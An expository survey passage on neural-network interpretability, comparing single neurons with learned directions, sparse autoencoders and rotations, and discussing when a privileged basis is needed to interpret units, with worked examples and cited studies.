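In the first experiment, as in earlier studies of this kind, participants could answer correctly without noticing the pattern that the neuron detects. If all the strong images show fish and all the weak ones show monkeys, for example, a participant can choose whichever new image has no monkey. In the other two experiments, the weak images came from the same or related categories as the strong ones. With this control, the dictionary elements' advantage in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. Colin and colleagues say that the control only partly solved the problem.

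The dictionary elements' results improved with depth in both networks, while the neurons' results did not change significantly. Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated the elements were on single neurons, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the layer) to 1 (a single neuron). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40. The elements were therefore far from both the neuron axes and an even spread.

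The design may favor the dictionary elements somewhat, because each was the dominant one of ten and the other nine were never tested. The results show that people find these learned directions easier to recognize than neurons, but the study included no random directions, so it doesn't show how neurons compare with those.

Other comparisons in image networks had similar results. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) found that people could interpret AlexNet's most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, more easily than its most important neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automated score, validated against a large set of human judgments, and found directions in convolutional networks that were more meaningful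 than single neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) included a small pilot test in which an automated rater evaluated images generated to illustrate 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse-autoencoder features. The neurons had a success rate of 28%, and the features did substantially better.

All of this is compatible with the rotation result in Network Dissection, because neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder than directions chosen to fit the data. De Varda and colleagues found this same ordering in the residual streams of language models.

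### Language models and automated explanations

The neurons in a language model and the features in a sparse autoencoder (the directions it learns) are too numerous for people to rate by hand, so researchers use other language models. One model is given passages with the activation of a neuron or feature on each token, and writes a short explanation. Another model uses only the explanation to predict the activations on new passages. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

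Neurons did badly in early tests of interpretability. Nick Cammarata, who started one such project at OpenAI, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Human ratings were also low. For a 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from a one-layer model on a scale up to 14. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. The features did much better, although Colin and colleagues note that a single rater judged all 162 units.

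The post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes an automated comparison of the interpretability of sparse-autoencoder features, the neurons of a 2,048-dimensional layer, random directions and principal components. The sparse-autoencoder features scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions. About the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons.

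A sparse autoencoder adds a negative bias to each feature and applies a ReLU, which removes weak activations, the hardest ones to explain. With a bias of −1, for example, activations of 0.3, 0.5 and 4 become 0, 0 and 3. This gave the features an advantage over the baselines. The post therefore includes a test with the bias removed, and the features still did significantly better than neurons and random directions, so their advantage comes at least partly from the directions themselves.

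These early results also depended on the information given to the explainer. An explanation based only on the strongest activations has the same weakness as the SoLU ratings, and one based only on the input can miss the neuron's effect on the output.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, without using explanations. Circuits of hidden units (MLP activations) were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates (MLP outputs). This comparison is close to a direct test of privilege because only the hidden units have a privileged basis, and a single linear map, the output matrix, separates the two sets.

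The model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", for example, and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. The score m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

To test a circuit, they kept its units as they were and set every other unit to its average activation. Two numbers describe the result:

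faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

The baseline is the model with every unit set to its average value. Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the baseline scores them equally. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If averaging only the circuit's units leaves a gap of 0.4 points, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

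They first used integrated gradients to choose the units. This method moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m over these steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. The units with the highest values make up the circuit. This method gave the 100-fold difference in size, but the circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

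One linear map can make such a difference because it can spread a single neuron's effect across many coordinates. Suppose one neuron determines which of the two verbs the model predicts, and its output vector has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. A circuit containing only that neuron keeps the whole effect, but a circuit of output coordinates needs many of them, because each holds a small part of the effect. Each coordinate it keeps also includes the contributions of the layer's other 14,335 neurons.

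The comparison is an imperfect control because the output matrix is not a rotation and the hidden layer has 3.5 times as many units as the output. The size difference doesn't explain the result, since a circuit would need more hidden units if the behavior were spread evenly over them. A random rotation of the hidden activations would still be a cleaner test, because it would keep the same number of units and preserve all the information. The pattern held in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in the 2-billion-parameter model the circuits of activations were also about 100 times smaller than the circuits of outputs.

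Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. For a given input, it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants, namely the attention patterns, the scale in each normalization layer, and the sigmoid factor in SiLU. A gated unit is then a product of two linear functions of its input. If the input grows by 1%, the product grows by about 2%, so multiplying the gradient by the input counts the unit's effect twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient. It needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten.

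With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap between neurons and the sparse-autoencoder features of the MLP outputs. The model has about 459,000 hidden units for each token. RelP only selects the units, and the final test runs on the original model. Neurons are also more practical because a sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the activations exactly, so its circuits may need an extra node for the error.

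A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so the researchers also looked at what the neurons respond to. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, has negative activations on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive ones on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. An automated description lists only the token "podem" for its positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for its negative ones. It doesn't mention plurality, the property that matters for the task, which suggests that some of the neurons' poor scores in automated tests come from the explainers.

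### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic had traced this kind of question in another model, using learned features instead of neurons, and found separate groups of features for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

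The researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The earlier study used the same six categories.

To check the labels, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's answer. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in ways that fit their labels, while scaling the "state" group did not change it. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

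They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this form. Scaling its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that the neuron has a consistent effect, which fits its description.

The 23 neurons were selected by hand from 257, so the example doesn't show how many of the others have a clear role. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that better methods for grouping and describing neurons are needed.

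### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further than Arora and colleagues, arguing that most neurons in modern models have an understandable role and that researchers had misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron in a gated layer has two.

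In InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that later became standard, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He concludes that the original neurons were hard to interpret because the deep layers had trained badly, not because the network had too few neurons for its features. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

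Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated rare features in the same neuron, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases of neurons with several meanings by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron with one meaning gains a related one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

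Cammarata says that the 90% figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines a concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater could count as three jobs rather than one. The figure also covers only neurons. To show that the axes are special, one would have to audit random directions in the same way and find a lower percentage, since a flexible definition of "one main job" could make many directions appear to have one.

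Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied what neurons compute in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLPs. They included random directions as baselines. Given their description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched the neuron off, putting back the strong activations predicted token by token from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

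Distinguishing a neuron's strong activations from random text is fairly easy, because a description only has to rule out text on other subjects. Predicting activations token by token is a harder test. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions were more precise for stronger activations, and they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This result is evidence about the axes because, after a random rotation, a layer's activations would roughly follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8% of coordinates would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Dropping the rest would probably raise the loss much more.

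*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, tests whether that sparsity holds for other models. It measures the share of neurons that each of 23 open models has to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, whose models don't use a mixture of experts, the share was 37.9% in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest, well above the 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' model. The share also fell with size in three other families without experts. But larger models have more neurons, so the number needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

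This limits how much the sparsity result can support Cammarata's claim. If a model uses a smaller share of its neurons on each token but a larger number of them, each neuron may be easier to describe while the whole computation becomes harder to follow. The advantage over rotated axes also shrinks, because the strongest 21.5% of normally distributed coordinates would already hold about two thirds of the squared length.

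### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, done for Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a view similar to Cammarata's using a different method. They studied both which inputs activate a neuron and what its output vector contributes to the model's predictions.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, so a person who saw only them would call the neuron polysemantic. But in both cases the neuron raises the probability of "John", a name that the automated description of its inputs doesn't mention. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

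This is a more forgiving standard than the one behind the 2023 ratings, which were based on whether a neuron's inputs have something in common. A neuron could meet the more forgiving standard by adding one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. That may be enough to explain what the neuron is doing on a particular token, but not to give it a single label.

Another reply concerns the text that researchers use. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability research set out to explain and anticipate problematic behavior in untested situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

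Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety problems in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons by their inputs and output vectors, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

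## Whether interpreting single units requires a privileged basis

Researchers often justify studying one neuron at a time by pointing out that neurons form a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues write that "it only makes sense to ask if a neuron is interpretable" when it belongs to such a basis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly states that a single neuron can represent a concept in a privileged basis, while in layers without one a concept may lie along any direction.

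### The argument

The reasoning behind the rule has three premises:

1. If a layer's function survives any rotation of its activations, the computation does not distinguish any coordinate from other directions.
2. A coordinate that nothing distinguishes has only the content of a random direction, where content means what a researcher can learn from its activation about the input or the output.
3. Studying a unit is worthwhile only if it has more content than a random direction.

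It follows that studying single units is worthwhile only in a privileged basis.

For the residual stream, the premise about rotations follows from the algebra, because no step of the computation depends on which directions the computer stores as coordinates. The weights of a particular model favor some directions, such as those the unembedding reads, but these directions rotate with the stream, and the algebra gives no reason for them to lie on the coordinate axes.

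The next step is weaker, because something other than the function can distinguish a coordinate. Training with Adam does this in the residual stream, where the native axes match other models and linguistic properties slightly better than random axes do. The conclusion holds only if "privileged" includes privilege by training. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a non-privileged basis, so applying their rule literally means dismissing its coordinates a little too quickly. De Varda and colleagues add that the opposite mistake is also possible. If coordinates have some special content, methods that ignore the axes, such as comparing only the distances between activation vectors, miss part of the structure.

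If neither the architecture nor training favors the coordinate axes, a single coordinate is unlikely to align closely with a feature. In a stream with 6,656 coordinates, the cosine between a coordinate and a random feature direction is typically about 0.012. Even the coordinate closest to that direction usually has a cosine of only about 0.05.

### Directions that the data singles out

The data can make some directions special even if the axes are arbitrary. In the earlier example of a word embedding that stored size and danger, the points formed a round cloud, which hid the directions for the two properties. Those directions can become visible if the properties are sparse.

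Suppose a layer with two coordinates and no activation function stores two independent properties of a text. The first is 1 for praise and −1 for a complaint, and the second is 1 for hot weather and −1 for cold weather. Each property is 0 in 90% of texts, and 1 and −1 are equally common in the rest. The layer stores praise along (0.87, 0.5) and hot weather along (−0.5, 0.87), which are the coordinate axes turned by 30 degrees. The first coordinate is 0.87 times the praise value minus 0.5 times the weather value, so it mixes the two properties.

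In 81% of texts both properties are 0 and the activation vector is (0, 0). In 9% only the first is present, and the vector lies on a line at 30 degrees to the first native axis. In another 9% only the second is present, and the vector lies on a line at 120 degrees. A plot of the activations shows a cross, and a person can identify both directions from it without knowing what they represent.

Kurtosis reveals these directions, but correlations don't, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every rotated version of the layer. Along a direction at an angle φ to the praise direction, the kurtosis is 3 + 7(cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ).

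| Direction, measured from the first native axis | Kurtosis, sparse properties | Kurtosis, bell-curve properties |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (native axis) | 7.4 | 3 |
| 30° (praise) | 10 | 3 |
| 75° (halfway between the two properties) | 6.5 | 3 |
| 90° (native axis) | 7.4 | 3 |
| 120° (weather) | 10 | 3 |

We can recover both properties, up to their order and sign, by searching for the directions with the highest kurtosis. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, relies on differences of this kind. If we rotate the layer by another 40 degrees, the cross turns with it and the search still finds it.

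The example does not contradict the premises about coordinates, since both native axes still mix the two properties. But it shows that a layer without privileged axes can have meaningful single directions that a researcher can find from the activations.

### Patterns along random directions

The data can also make a direction look more meaningful than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows this in BERT, an older language model from Google. A single coordinate of its activations, or a linear combination of coordinates, can appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

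The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space and to the narrow range of English sentences in common text collections.

Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with a feature for legal text and 0.2 with a feature for cooking. The sentences with the highest activations are about court cases in a collection of news articles, but about cooking in a collection of recipes and restaurant reviews. Someone who saw only one collection would give the direction a simple label that fails on the other.

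The illusion affects both single coordinates and combinations of them, but the neurons of an MLP may still be more meaningful than random directions. In image networks, where an activation function does act on the units, Bau and colleagues found detectors for far fewer concepts after randomly rotating the representation.

The BERT result also supports the premise that a unit is worth studying only if it is more meaningful than a random direction. Linear combinations of coordinates can seem to encode a simple concept, so finding one along a single coordinate doesn't show that the coordinate is special. The premise applies only to interpretation, since an engineer who stores a model in 4-bit numbers has to examine single coordinates whatever they mean.

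### Splitting a polysemantic neuron

According to this argument, single-unit analysis requires a privileged basis, but having one isn't enough. A neuron in a privileged basis can still be polysemantic, though researchers can start from such a neuron and separate the features it responds to.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use a method called ROTATE that needs only the model's weights. It multiplies one of a neuron's weight vectors w by the unembedding to score each token in the vocabulary. If a neuron stands for one concept, a few related tokens should get extreme scores and the rest should score near the average, so the kurtosis of the scores should be high. They tested this on neurons that earlier work had identified as encoding a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons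 from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

ROTATE then splits a neuron in four steps:

1. Start from w and search for a rotated version v whose token scores have a higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving away from w.
2. Record v as one "vocabulary channel" of the neuron.
3. Hide the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find something else.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

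To test the channels, the researchers had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if its neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. They sampled 100 neurons per layer and compared ROTATE with two baselines, which picked the sparse-autoencoder features closest to each neuron's weights.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better of the two autoencoder baselines | Random |
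|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The comparison somewhat favors ROTATE, because those autoencoders weren't trained to split neuron weights. A more direct test is to remove one channel from the weight vector, which switched off the neuron's response to inputs that fit the channel and preserved its response to others. The channels are still incomplete, since 29% of them failed this test even in the best layer.

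ROTATE uses both a neuron from the MLP's hidden layer, where the activation function fixes the privileged axes, and directions in the residual stream, which has no privileged axes. It identifies these directions, called channels, using the vocabulary. Rotating the residual stream and the unembedding together leaves every token score unchanged, so the search for channels doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates.

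### Learned rotations

Other methods look for directions by testing their effect on the model's output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a tiny linear network that computes "p and q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates them by 20 degrees to get two hidden values and answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1.8.

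| Input (p, q) | Hidden values | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.8 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.2 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

To test whether the first hidden unit stores p, we run the network on (0, 1) but give that unit the value it has for (1, 1). If it stored p, the answer would change to "true". The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false" and the unit does not store p. Suppose we instead rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, replace the first rotated coordinate with its value for (1, 1), and then restore the rotation. The hidden values become (0.60, 1.28) and the answer changes to "true". The network does store p separately, but in a direction that doesn't line up with either unit. Geiger and colleagues call the negative result for single units spurious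 because the choice of basis was arbitrary.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate values, and training adjusts the rotation until swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. In one test, a network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. With the learned rotation, every swap had the effect expected if the network computed the two comparisons separately and then compared the results. In both tasks they studied, the learned directions did at least as well as the best groups of neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies an extended version, which also learns how many dimensions each value needs, to the language model Alpaca.

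These directions depend on the algorithm that the researcher proposed, and a successful swap doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how the test can go wrong. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on all normal inputs. Swapping either coordinate alone between two normal inputs doesn't change the output. But swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the property, (1, 0), into one without it, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output can change as if the direction carried the property. According to the paper, directions that are inactive on normal inputs but can affect the output probably exist in any high-dimensional activation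 space.

Researchers can also use the weights to choose directions. The Local Interaction Basis, from Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), drops directions that don't affect the next layer and aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the derivatives between layers. In networks trained on modular addition and on small photographs, it isolated more of the features that matter for the computation than principal components did. In GPT-2 Small and a smaller model trained on children's stories, its directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. The method assumes that a layer holds no more features than dimensions, which may be why it didn't improve interpretability in these language models.

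### How far to trust sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need a proposed algorithm, and they allow more features than dimensions. This makes their task much harder than the praise and weather example, which had two coordinates for two properties. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

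They also trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B while restricting some of the weights to random values. These scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge.

One restricted version kept the cosine between each output direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or higher, and it matched the ordinary autoencoders on interpretability. This restriction is fairly loose, because a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can still turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, much higher than chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The result shows that a high score isn't proof that the exact directions are right, but it doesn't show that the directions are arbitrary.

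Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Common quality measures and automated explanations often did not distinguish these autoencoders from autoencoders for trained transformers. Text has so much structure that even a random network's activations can contain recognizable directions, so good scores alone don't show that the model learned those directions.

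### Describing a unit and stating what it does

Interpreting a unit can mean describing the inputs that activate it or explaining its role in the computation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They studied 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4-written explanations scored at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of the model's neurons reach.

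For the descriptive test, they wrote texts that fit each explanation and collected texts that activated the neuron. The neuron was active on 64% of the texts that fit its explanation, and 50% of the texts that activated it fit the explanation. They also show why a high score can hide such errors. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the score will probably still be perfect, because the ten passages used for scoring rarely contain "2001".

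The causal test uses prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has for a different year should change the answer to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. However, a concept may be spread over many neurons, so changing one of them would have little effect even if it contributes. GPT-2 XL's neurons form a privileged basis, but this did not guarantee that their explanations were accurate or that the neurons had a causal role.

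The argument from rotations supports requiring a privileged basis mainly for interpretation in the causal sense. A description of what activates a coordinate can be accurate in any layer. For example, coordinate 40 of a query has a definite value for each token, and a person could describe the tokens where it is high. That description may not hold after a change of basis, because an equivalent model can have a quite different coordinate 40. A privileged basis gives a reason to expect a better description than a random direction would allow, but describing a coordinate doesn't require one.

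In a layer that allows rotations, a rotated copy of the model can perform the same computation without any coordinate that behaves like coordinate 40. Being a coordinate is therefore not enough to show that the model uses coordinate 40 as a step in its computation. In an MLP, the activation function or gate acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron is a step in the computation regardless of how we describe it.

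Interpreting a unit requires a privileged basis only if researchers chose the unit because it is a coordinate. In Geiger and colleagues' network, the direction that stores p has a causal role although no axis is special, and it keeps that role if we rotate the layer. If training has aligned a residual-stream coordinate with a property, that direction would also keep any causal role after a rotation, though it would no longer be a coordinate.

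### The case for neurons

The strongest reason to study neurons is that the model itself defines them. A GELU layer's function determines its neurons, so researchers who examine the same layer start from the same units. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, depend on the autoencoder's size, training and random initialization. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) points out that researchers can find neurons without adding anything to the model, while finding other directions often requires a classifier or an autoencoder.

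*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds that a researcher can remove a neuron to test what it does, and can repeat a reading on other inputs, at another point in training or on another model of the same architecture. According to the paper, the field moved away from neurons because a neuron can mix several meanings, a list of neurons for a concept has no stated cutoff, and findings in one study often did not carry over to the next.

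A neuron's mixed meanings matter less when the goal is to trace a computation. A circuit can include a polysemantic neuron as long as the neuron's effect on the task is clear. Arora and colleagues needed about as few neurons as autoencoder features to reproduce a behavior.

### The case for directions

The best argument for directions is that if a layer holds more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. The case is even clearer in the residual stream and inside attention heads, which have no neurons. Information passes between layers through the residual stream, so explaining a whole model requires directions there even if every MLP neuron has a clear meaning.

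Researchers can also build directions from neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026) approximate a matrix of an MLP's activations on many inputs as a product ZY. Colin and colleagues did much the same for image networks, but here only Y has to be non-negative. Each column of Z is a pattern of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y records how strongly each input uses each pattern. Multiplying a pattern by the MLP's output matrix gives a direction in the residual stream.

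In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these directions steered the models' behavior better than sparse-autoencoder features did, and better than a strong supervised method that takes the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a concept. Related features often shared some neurons.

This method relies on the privileged basis even though its features are not single neurons. Each feature combines only a few neurons, but a random rotation of the hidden layer would spread it across nearly all the coordinates.
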